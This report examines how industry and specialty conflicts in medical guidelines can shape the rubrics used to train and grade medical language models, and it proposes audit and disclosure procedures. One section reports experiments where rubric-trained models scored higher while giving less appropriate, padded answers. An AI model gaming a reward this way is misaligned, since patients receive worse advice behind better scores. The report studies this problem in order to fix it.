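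Two kinds of grading error matter for conditional recommendations. In 32.9% of the 53,447 errors across medical and science questions, the criterion required two things and the grader accepted one. In another 16.6%, the answer made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. Suppose a carefully written criterion requires "drug A as one option, with an explanation that the evidence is uncertain". Accepting drug A alone trains the model to leave out the rest, so its answers may omit the strength of the recommendation even when the criterion includes it.

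Problems remained even with a better grader. The three judges preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the untrained one on 85.8% of medical prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The team trained each version only once and used models as the final judges, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.

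The September experiment, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, found the same reversal with Qwen3-4B. The researchers measured coverage with HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, and appropriateness with a separate set of physician-agreed criteria that they kept out of training. The table gives both scores out of 100, averaged over three runs for each trained version.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
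|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Usual sum of points | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only for a complete group | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with added failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The model trained on the usual sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had agreed on. One of them required that the answer not bury the referral in text.

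Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to what rubrics leave out. The September researchers attribute it to summing points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision by meeting easier criteria. The medical results support their explanation, because grouping the criteria helped even though the wording stayed the same. But even the best version scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, so summing points doesn't fully explain the reversal.

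Grouping could also give a conflicted criterion more influence on the score. If the 7 points for drug A and the 5 for asking about kidney disease formed one group, an answer that included the kidney question but recommended another drug would earn none of the 12 points. The method assumes that every criterion in the group belongs there.

Both experiments show that training can raise a model's score while worsening qualities that the rubric doesn't measure. A criterion that rewards naming a drug is easy to meet, because the model can do it in a few words. Neither experiment shows that a model learned a panel's bias. Both used rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that language models generated, and neither traced the criteria to guidelines or checked whether the trained models favoured any company's products.

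### Whether a slant carries over to new questions

A model that learned to favor drug A would do limited damage if it recommended the drug only for the patients in its training set. The closest evidence on whether such a slant spreads comes from politics. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into a rubric, then changed the weights on liberal and conservative arguments. For each question, they picked the highest-scoring answer from a fixed pool, and they trained a model on the selected answers.

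Shifting a rubric's weight towards conservative arguments made all three tested models more conservative, including on political topics kept out of training. Only the rubric weights changed between versions, so this is good evidence that a preference in a rubric can pass to a model and spread beyond the training questions. However, a general preference for one side of politics may spread more easily than a preference for one drug. The models also learned from selected examples rather than through reinforcement learning, so the result may not transfer directly to a medical rubric reward.

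In another experiment, the team added gender stereotypes to the preference judgements that reward models learn from, then trained models to recommend jobs. Ordinary reward models passed on much of the bias, while rubric-based ones passed on little. The rubric could measure only whether a model treated men and women differently, and none of its items favoured stereotyped jobs. A rubric would not give the same protection in the case of drug A, because the criterion itself names the favoured drug.

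Shen and colleagues gave their trained 9-billion-parameter model patient cases along with passages from guidelines outside its training set. It chose the recommended action in 68.3% of cases, compared with 58.7% for the starting model. This suggests that guideline training makes a model better at applying whatever guideline it receives, good or bad. The test doesn't show which treatments the model would favour without a guideline.

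Specialty interests could enter training in the same way. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tziakouri and Menolascina that used reinforcement learning to align models with the American College of Radiology's criteria for when imaging is appropriate. A society whose members perform the scans therefore helps define the right answer, although this doesn't make the resulting model biased.

### How many criteria could be affected

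A rough estimate multiplies four shares. Only the first comes from a rubric, and the middle two are assumptions.

| Share | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical criteria that a guideline or similar document supports | 86% | 86% | 86% | Measured in HealthBench Professional, with a rough correction for errors |
| Of these, criteria that favour a particular drug or device | 10% | 20% | 40% | Assumed |
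| Of these, criteria that rely on panels with industry ties | 50% | 75% | 90% | Assumed |
| Of these, recommendations that would not have been favourable without the ties | 8% | 21% | 31% | Derived from the 2020 Cochrane review; assumes that the ties caused the whole difference |
| **All four multiplied** | **0.3%** | **2.7%** | **9.6%** | |

This gives about 3, 27 or 95 of the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional. The assumed 75% matches an earlier study's figure for the share of Canadian guidelines with at least one author who declared a conflict, but nobody has checked the panels behind this benchmark. The true number could also be zero, because the Cochrane data on guidelines alone are compatible with no effect.

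The estimate could be too high because a supporting passage doesn't show that the physician took the criterion from the guideline. It could be too low because it leaves out specialty interests and cases where industry ties turned "an option" into "the first choice". Multiplying the shares also assumes that each stays the same across the groups, although drug recommendations may come from panels with more industry ties than average. The estimate also counts criteria equally, but their effect in training depends on their points and on how the model's answers vary.

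The central figure of 2.7% estimates how many criteria favour a treatment because of industry ties, not how many give bad advice.

### An experiment to test inheritance directly

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on criteria from a conflicted guideline and then measured whether the model favoured the same treatments as the guideline. Existing methods make such a test feasible.

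Researchers would start with pairs of guidelines that answer the same question differently, such as the invented national guideline that prefers class A tablets and the government one that prefers an older medicine. For each pair, they would write two rubrics that differ only in the criteria taken from the source guideline, keeping the points and level of detail the same. They would train two copies of the same base model, one on each rubric, with the same prompts, grader and settings. Any supervised examples would also have to be the same for both models or neutral on the disputed treatment. Several runs per rubric would show how much results vary by chance.

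Bergamaschi and colleagues offer a way to build the test cases. They used language models to find differences between the US and international editions of *BMJ Best Practice*, a clinical reference, and wrote 731 patient scenarios with separate scoring criteria for each edition. Seven Gemini models scored an average of 11.1 percentage points higher on the US versions, so a model's answers can match one source better than another before any special training. Researchers using this method would need to measure that difference in the base model first.

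When Bergamaschi and colleagues put the wrong edition of a guideline in the prompt, scores fell sharply. Prompts in the inheritance test should therefore contain no guideline text, so that the test measures what the model learned in training.

The main result would be how often each model recommends class A tablets first for the same patients. Physicians who don't know which model wrote an answer could record the recommended drug without scoring its quality. If one model recommended the tablets to 65 of 100 patients and the other to 45, the difference of 20 points would be the effect of the source guideline. The cases should include:

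- patients like those in training;
- patients for whom both guidelines recommend the same drug, where a difference would mean that one model had overlearned its preference;
- diseases outside the training set, to see whether a preference for new drugs spreads.

Training a third model without the disputed criteria would show whether each guideline pushed the model towards its preferred drug or only one did. Training a fourth with the class A criterion cut to 1 point would test whether group comparisons cancel much of the reduction.

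A difference on new diseases would be more informative than one on the first set of patients, which the reward directly favours. Neither would prove that a conflict of interest caused the slant, since two guidelines can disagree for good reasons. To study that, researchers would need many pairs of guidelines in which only one panel had industry ties and both had similar evidence. They would also need independent experts to judge which treatment the evidence supports. Otherwise, they could mistake the spread of a sound recommendation for the spread of a bias.

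## Deciding what to do with a criterion from a conflicted guideline

A conflict of interest alone is a poor reason to change a rubric, because a conflicted panel can give good advice. After tracing a criterion and checking the panel behind it, an auditor also has to consider how certain the evidence is and whether a body with less at stake reached the same conclusion.

### A decision procedure

The auditor can start with criteria that favour a particular drug, device, test or service, since those are the ones a panel member could profit from. The auditor can then ask three questions about each.

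1. **How certain is the evidence?** The rating should come from a systematic review where possible, because a conflicted panel may rate its own evidence generously.
2. **Does a less conflicted body agree?** A guideline that copied the recommendation doesn't count, and neither does one from a society with the same interest.
3. **How serious is the conflict?** It is serious if a chair or at least half the voters had a direct interest in the product or service, or if a funder with such an interest took part in the work. It is limited if fewer than half the voters had one. If the panel published no declarations, the conflict is unknown.

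The cut-off of half the voters follows the Institute of Medicine's minority rule. There is no clear evidence that conflicts start to matter at that point, so the cut-off is only a convention.

| Certainty of the evidence | Less conflicted body | No conflict or a limited one | Serious or unknown conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or moderate | Agrees | Keep | Keep |
| High or moderate | Has not considered the question | Keep | Check the panel's summary against a systematic review, then keep or change the source |
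| High or moderate | Disagrees | Find out why, and accept both options if the dispute is about values | The same, but use the less conflicted source if the dispute is about the evidence |
| Low or very low | Agrees | Reword | Reword, and add a criterion on harms |
| Low or very low | Has not considered the question | Reword | Accept any defensible option, or remove |
| Low or very low | Disagrees | Accept either option | Accept either option, and add a criterion on harms |

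The two right-hand columns are similar because weak evidence calls for cautious wording whoever sat on the panel. A conflict matters most when the evidence is weak and no other body has considered the question, because the criterion then rests on little except the panel's judgement.

The invented class A criterion belongs in the bottom right-hand cell because a co-chair had industry ties, the evidence was low-certainty, and a government guideline preferred an older medicine. The criterion could be changed to "Recommends a class A tablet or the older medicine first, with a reason that fits this patient" and still be worth six points.

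### Keeping, rewording or widening a criterion

Removing a well-supported criterion to punish a conflicted panel would discard good advice and make the model worse. The auditor should still note the conflict in the provenance record, since the guideline's next edition may rest on weaker evidence.

Rewording a criterion changes how confidently the model should state a claim. *EvidenceAgentBench*, which tests how well models summarise medical research, gives an answer one point for wording that matches the certainty of the evidence: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" or "likely" for moderate, "may" or "might" for low, and "very uncertain" for very low. It deducts three points if the answer presents an effect as proven or rates the evidence more than one level too high.

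Models need this correction. The four tested there missed the point about wording in 19% to 33% of runs, more often than any other point, and 78% of the answers that missed it were too confident. The rubrics are one author's drafts that physicians are still reviewing, but a second grading model gave the same result.

A carefully written criterion doesn't help if the grader ignores part of it. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which graders give high scores to answers that lack the required information. Splitting a compound criterion into single claims makes this less likely. The developer can also test the grader by sending it every criterion with an empty answer, which should meet none of them. *EvidenceAgentBench* reworded its penalty for refusals after its first such test, in which the grader treated the empty answer as a refusal on 14 of 30 questions.

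Widening a criterion to accept any defensible option works well for disputes about values and choices between similar treatments. It removes the advantage for one company's product without implying that the product is bad. The rubric should list the accepted options and the patients each one suits. If the criterion only requires "a reasonable treatment", the grader will judge what is reasonable using whatever guidelines were in its training data.

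A wide criterion can also let a model list everything instead of answering the question. One remedy is to reward the model for explaining the disagreement. *FaithMed* (2026) has one criterion for explicitly naming a discrepancy between retrieved sources and another for explaining why one source deserves more weight. One of its examples of good reasoning gives guideline language from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention priority over a background article. That is usually sensible, but it rewards deference to the issuing body regardless of who was on the panel.

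### Changing the source

Moving to an independent guideline keeps the rubric tied to a published recommendation, but the new panel needs the same check as the old one. For ivabradine, the heart drug in the European case, a developer might find *Expert Consensus on Ivabradine-based Therapy for Heart Rate Management* (Mohan, Sathyamurthy and colleagues, 2023). This Indian consensus statement has an author from the medical affairs department of Lupin, a drug company, so the developer would have to find out whether Lupin sells ivabradine before using it as the independent source.

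A systematic review is often a better choice because it reports what a treatment does and leaves the recommendation to others. *EvidenceAgentBench* took its reference answers from Cochrane reviews, recording the direction and size of each effect, the certainty of the evidence and the harms. Reviews have limits as a source for rubrics, though. Of 85 recent Cochrane records, 35 could not provide a suitable question about an effect that matters to patients. The other 50 provided 65 questions, and for 30 of those the evidence was of low or very low certainty or did not exist.

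Reviews' conclusions also change. Of the 29 questions that could be compared with an earlier version of the review, 11 had a different conclusion in the new one. A criterion based on a review therefore needs a date and a plan for rechecking, just as one based on a guideline does.

The models in the benchmark could search for the review. Their answers failed in 29.8% of cases when they never retrieved it, compared with 2.3% when they read it. In training, a model that has to answer from memory might learn to guess a certainty rating because the rubric rewards one. Developers should give it the evidence or ask only for cautious wording.

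### Changing the points or adding and removing criteria

A developer can quickly cut a criterion's points without changing its text. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, labels each item Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, so a developer could move a drug recommendation from Essential to Optional. But the model would still earn more for naming the favoured drug, and training that compares answers within a group can cancel much of the cut. Cutting points makes sense when the advice is sound but minor, but it doesn't fix a criterion that favours the wrong option.

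A criterion about harms, or about the option of doing less, covers what a conflicted panel may have left out. Kaul and Khurshid point out that screening can be counterproductive when it finds problems to treat without improving patients' outcomes, and a model should earn points for explaining this. An answer can still earn points for both recommending the drug and listing its side effects, so a harms criterion helps inform the patient but doesn't remove the rubric's preference for the drug.

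Extra criteria also encourage longer answers. Med Evidence Bench asked two models for short, normal and detailed answers, and scores rose by about 0.058 for every 1,000 extra characters. Replacing an existing criterion is therefore better than adding one, if the points allow it.

Removing a criterion is the cleanest way to stop rewarding a doubtful recommendation, and the right one when nobody can find support for the recommendation outside a seriously conflicted panel. But removing the class A criterion from the invented diabetes rubric cuts the positive points from 15 to 9, which raises the share for the question about kidney disease from a third to more than half. The rubric also no longer scores the main thing the patient asked about, and any preference the model already had for class A tablets would remain.

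### A criterion on ivabradine for angina

Suppose a patient with stable angina can't tolerate a beta blocker and asks what else might help. A hypothetical first draft of a rubric criterion gives six points if the answer "recommends ivabradine as the alternative to a beta blocker".

The 2006 European guideline called ivabradine an alternative, but the rubric writer's draft calls it *the* alternative. The auditor should correct this before considering the panel's conflicts of interest.

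The conflict is serious because the chair co-directed a company that helped run trials of ivabradine. The drug can relieve symptoms, but there is no good evidence that it prevents heart attacks or deaths in these patients. *Angina in 2022*, a review article, reports that in the INITIATIVE trial ivabradine matched the beta blocker atenolol in extending exercise time and reducing angina attacks. In the larger SIGNIFY trial, adding ivabradine to standard care did not improve outcomes.

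The drug's European licence supports allowing it but not preferring it, and the review article describes it as a second-line treatment. But the article would be a poor replacement source because it says the drug improved cardiac outcomes in the BEAUTIFUL trial, which did not meet its primary endpoint. A developer who based the criterion on this article to remove bias could introduce that error.

The best choice is to accept several drugs and penalise the exaggerated claim.

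| Final criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Suggests at least one drug from the attached list of alternatives for relieving angina (ivabradine is on the list but not required) | +4 |
| Asks about the patient's heart rate or rhythm | +1 |
| Asks what other medicines the patient takes | +1 |
| Claims that ivabradine prevents heart attacks or prolongs life in stable angina | −4 |

The positive points still total six, so the rest of the rubric keeps its share. An answer that suggests a different suitable drug can now earn all six instead of none. The question about rhythm is included because ivabradine's licence covers patients with a normal heart rhythm, according to *Ivabradine drug utilization study in five European countries*. The attached list should follow the current product information for each drug, since regulators added restrictions on ivabradine in 2014.

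Emergencies need a separate scenario. *Ivabradine in patients with acute ST-elevation myocardial infarction* notes that the European Medicines Agency advises against the drug in unstable angina and heart attacks. The article pooled trials in heart attack patients, some of them small and short, and concluded that ivabradine was safe and effective at slowing the heart, but found no significant effect on deaths. A penalty for recommending the drug in an emergency should therefore stay until regulators change their advice.

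### A criterion on how often to have a mammogram

In the second example, a 55-year-old American woman at average risk asks how often she should have a mammogram. The main US bodies agree that she should be screened at this age, so the only question is how often. The first draft, also invented, gives six points for "recommends a mammogram every year".

The criterion comes from the American College of Radiology, whose members perform the scans. The US Preventive Services Task Force and the American College of Physicians both advise screening every two years, and no randomised trial has compared the two intervals and reported deaths. In the decision table, this criterion falls under serious specialty interest, weak evidence and disagreement from less conflicted bodies.

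Changing "every year" to "every two years" and keeping the six points would impose a different answer on every woman, though the dispute is partly about values. It would also train the model to reject a schedule that many cancer specialists recommend. These problems would remain even though the new criterion would follow a body whose members don't earn fees from each scan.

| Final criterion | Points |
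|---|---|
| Presents yearly and two-yearly screening as reasonable choices, or recommends one and acknowledges the other | +2 |
| Says that yearly screening leads to more false alarms | +2 |
| Says that it is uncertain whether yearly screening prevents more deaths | +1 |
| Asks about family history or other reasons for higher risk | +1 |
| Claims that trials have proved one interval saves more lives than the other | −3 |

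The answer "Have one every year" scored six points under the draft and now scores zero. An answer that recommends yearly scans, mentions the option of a scan every two years, and explains the false alarms earns four points. An equally informative answer that recommends a scan every two years also earns four.

The radiologists could object that the rubric gives two points for mentioning false alarms and only one for mentioning the possible extra deaths. Equal points would be just as easy to defend. A panel of women who have been through screening would be better able than the developer to decide the points, and the developer should at least ask reviewers from both sides whether the wording is fair.

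No criterion requires the model to name the organisations, because that would partly test its recall of sources, which Tan and colleagues found to be poor. The scenario specifies the country because a rubric for another health system would need its own sources.

### Conflicts among rubric writers

In both examples, the rubric writer had a lot of freedom. A cardiologist paid by a drug company could choose the list of alternatives, and a radiologist could decide how to describe false alarms. The people who write and approve criteria therefore need conflict-of-interest rules too.

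Med Evidence Bench keeps physicians with a direct conflict out of the final decision on a criterion, which is a good start. But its rule covers ties to AI models, related products and guideline organisations and doesn't mention drug or device companies, and a conflicted physician could still draft the criterion. Only two of the team's 14 clinicians settled disputes, so if one had a conflict, the other would have to decide alone or the team would need a substitute.

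*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents MedCheck, a checklist of 46 criteria for medical benchmarks, and uses it to score 56 benchmarks. None of the criteria addresses conflicts of interest. The closest ones cover the experts' qualifications and roles, the authority and reliability of the sources, and expert review of the data. A benchmark could earn full marks on all of these even if one drug company had paid every expert and every member of the guideline panel.

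Other projects describe their experts in ways that help only partly:

- *PhysicianBench* (2026) lists the department and years of experience of its 11 clinician reviewers. The departments help an auditor look for specialty interests, but the reviewers were checking that each task matched a specialist's original answer, so the specialist's interests matter as well.
- *ProMedical* (2026) requires five years of clinical practice. Its "conflict resolution" procedure is for disagreements between experts and has nothing to do with their finances.
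- *MedFabric* (2026) discarded its annotators' identifying details after recruitment. This protects their privacy, but it also means nobody can look them up in a payment register later.
- *BRIDGE* (2025) lists its authors' interests, including one author's research grants from the drug companies Takeda, AbbVie and UCB. The list covers the whole paper, so a reader can't tell which tasks, if any, an interest might affect.

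A project can protect its writers' privacy and still check for conflicts. It could collect declarations of interest before discarding names, then publish a short description such as "two of nine writers received fees from makers of diabetes drugs and did not work on the criteria about those drugs".

Specialty interests are easy to miss. The clinicians behind *GAPS*, the lung cancer benchmark, include members of a thoracic surgery department, and surgery is one of the treatments for lung cancer. That is a reason to ask a cancer physician and a radiotherapist to review the criteria that compare treatments, though it doesn't show that the rubric favours surgery.

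The rubric's owner can also have a stake. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a dispute that followed a *Nature Medicine* comparison in which general models beat specialist medical tools. OpenEvidence, which makes one of the specialist tools, objected that HealthBench scores answers largely on arbitrary style and pointed out that OpenAI created it. OpenAI benefits if its models do well on its test, and OpenEvidence benefits if readers distrust a test on which its product did badly. These interests are a reason to examine the public criteria instead of taking either company's word.

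Language models now write many rubrics. *ConRub-Med* (2026) combines criteria from several models, and two medical experts rated the results as more clinically relevant than criteria from a single model. But models trained on the same guidelines may share the same slant, so their agreement isn't independent support for a criterion. *ConRub-Med* also warns that errors in the criteria can become training signals. A model can't declare its interests or recuse itself, so the conflict rules should apply to the people who choose the source documents and approve the generated criteria.

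Under a workable rule, each writer would declare company payments from the past three years, income from relevant services, roles in guidelines and ties to AI developers. Anyone with a direct interest could advise on a criterion but not draft or approve it. Each disputed criterion would need approval from at least two people from different professions who have no direct interest in it.

### Weighting scores by the evidence

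Developers could also change the scoring system instead of repairing criteria one at a time. Mutisya and colleagues propose weighting scores by the evidence, and they also want feedback from patients' later outcomes.

In a hypothetical version, a criterion keeps all its points if the evidence is of high certainty, three-quarters if moderate, half if low and a quarter if very low. The class A criterion, which rests on low-certainty evidence, would drop from six points to three. Nobody would have to prove that the panel was biased, and the same rule would apply to every company's drug.

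Whoever rates the evidence can bias this weighting. If the conflicted panel rated the evidence "high" instead of "low", the criterion would keep all six points, and the panel's influence would look like a scientific judgement. Med Evidence Bench, for example, takes its certainty ratings from the source documents, so a developer who used them as weights would rely on the panel under audit.

The ratings should come from methodologists or systematic reviewers without ties to the product. A developer could test how much this matters by scoring the same answers with the original ratings and the independent ones. If the preferred drug changes, the auditor knows which ratings to examine.

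Weights that accurately reflect the strength of the evidence can still be too low for some vital advice, which has little formal evidence because nobody would run the trial. A rubric shouldn't take three-quarters of the points from "call an ambulance" for that reason. Safety criteria need their own weights, based on the harm an error could cause. This exception needs limits, since a specialty society could describe almost any test as a safety measure.

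### Training on treatment outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid propose a more radical change. They want developers to train medical models on records of what happened to patients after treatment, and to test them mainly against randomised experiments. A patient's recovery doesn't depend on who sat on a guideline panel, so this approach could in principle reveal where a panel was wrong.

Hardly anyone does this yet. Kaul and Khurshid examined 789 studies that tested language models on treatment planning or recommendations, drawn from a collection of 4,609 clinical evaluations. About 89% of these studies used guidelines or human opinion as the right answer, and only 16 offered a reusable test of treatment based on real outcomes. Among the general medical models they surveyed, only small ones trained on health records had learned from treatments and outcomes together, and those models process sequences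 of medical events instead of language.

The main scientific difficulty is confounding. Doctors choose treatments for a reason, so patients who get different drugs usually differ in other ways. In this invented example, two drugs are equally good.

| | Mild cases | Deaths | Severe cases | Deaths | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 40 (20%) | 8% |
| Older drug | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 160 (20%) | 17% |

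A model trained only on the totals would estimate that the new drug halves the death rate. This is easy to correct here because the records include how ill each patient was. In practice, the important difference may be one that nobody recorded.

Conflicts of interest can affect the records too. Company payments influence which drugs doctors prescribe, and guidelines influence which patients get them. If a company promoted the new drug mainly to clinics with healthier patients, the records would make it look better than it is.

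Kaul and Khurshid suggest building tests that imitate randomised trials. In this method, called target trial emulation, researchers specify the trial they would like to run and then analyse existing records as if they had run it. This avoids some mistakes but can't account for unrecorded differences between patients. Kaul and Khurshid prefer real trials for testing because randomisation can account for these differences. They acknowledge that trials also have flaws, including small samples, dropouts and patients unlike those in ordinary clinics. Companies also fund many trials and choose the comparisons.

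The data are another limit. Kaul and Khurshid concede that most databases of health records are not ready for large-scale training. US law requires standard formats, but two hospitals can use the same format and still mean different things by an entry. One of the larger free datasets, CRITICAL, covers about 400,000 patients, all of whom needed critical care, so it would be little help with questions about stable angina or routine mammograms.

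Outcome data also can't determine what patients value. Even with perfect data on the deaths and false alarms to expect from yearly and two-yearly screening, women would still disagree about which to choose. For now, outcome data are most useful for checking individual criteria, as SIGNIFY does for ivabradine. Kaul and Khurshid themselves expect the shift to take years.

### Objections to auditing rubrics

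The first objection is that checking criteria takes too long. Experts on *ProMedical* needed about 30 minutes to assess one item, which included a question, two answers and a detailed rubric. If each of the 48,562 criteria in HealthBench took as long, checking them all would take one person about 12 years of full-time work.

On the earlier rough assumptions, only about 170 of the 985 clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional need that much attention, because they have support in a guideline or similar document and favour a particular drug or device. At 30 minutes each, they would take 85 hours, or roughly two working weeks. At the $50 an hour that *MedFabric* paid its annotators, the work would cost about $4,250, though senior physicians would charge more. Looking up panel members would add to the time and cost, but only once per guideline.

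A developer without the resources for even that could skip the payment searches and match each criterion's wording to the certainty of the evidence. That would fix many of the criteria where a conflict of interest could do the most harm.

The second objection, which is well founded, is that rejecting guidelines brings back the individual opinion they were meant to replace. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), eight physicians judged whether each choice in 50 cases promoted, violated or was neutral toward particular values, such as a patient's autonomy. Any two physicians agreed only 59% of the time on average, and most disagreements were about whether a value was at stake at all. A single rubric writer who decided how much a false alarm matters would be giving a personal view.

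But most of the options in the decision table keep a published source and add a second guideline, a systematic review or more cautious wording. Where doctors disagree about values, accepting several answers relies less on one person's opinion than choosing one. The objection is strongest against removing a criterion and letting a physician write a new one from experience, so that should be the last resort.

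Others worry that developers would end up deciding what counts as good medical care. AI companies are not licensed to practise medicine, and one edit to a rubric could affect advice to millions of people. A company might also drop a criterion because its model keeps failing it, and give the panel's conflicts of interest as the reason.

But developers already make such choices whenever they pick one guideline over another or give a recommendation six points, and an audit makes those choices visible. Following a guideline doesn't relieve them of responsibility. Kaul and Khurshid point out that guidelines are not legally binding on doctors, and that departing from one is not in itself malpractice.

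A developer could be free to make a criterion more cautious or have it accept more options, but would need a published guideline or systematic review before rewarding a new treatment. Clinicians from outside the company should approve changes to treatment advice without seeing how the company's model scores on them. *EvidenceAgentBench* offers a practical format in which physicians mark each criterion "keep", "edit", "delete" or "unsure", settle their differences in writing, and record every decision in a change log.

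Outsiders such as patient groups and specialty societies also need a way to object when they spot a mistake. In the MedCheck survey, Chen and colleagues found that 35 of 56 benchmarks had no public channel for feedback and 45 had no clear maintenance plan.

### A disclosure statement to publish with a rubric

A short statement can give users most of what they need to judge a rubric. The numbers in this example are invented.

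> We traced 310 of this rubric's 400 criteria to a guideline or systematic review and could not trace the other 90. Sixty-two of the 310 favour a particular drug, device, test or service. In March 2026 we checked the panels behind these 62, using published declarations, members' specialties and Open Payments, which does not cover members outside the United States. For 14 criteria, a panel chair or at least half the voters had a direct interest. We kept five of these criteria, reworded four, widened three to accept other options and removed two. The change log gives our reasons and sources. Nine clinicians wrote and approved the rubric's criteria. Two had received fees from makers of diabetes drugs and did not draft or approve criteria on diabetes. Our company paid all nine and sells a model trained on this rubric. We will recheck a criterion when its source changes, and all of them by March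 2027. We welcome corrections at the address in the change log and publish every objection with our reply.
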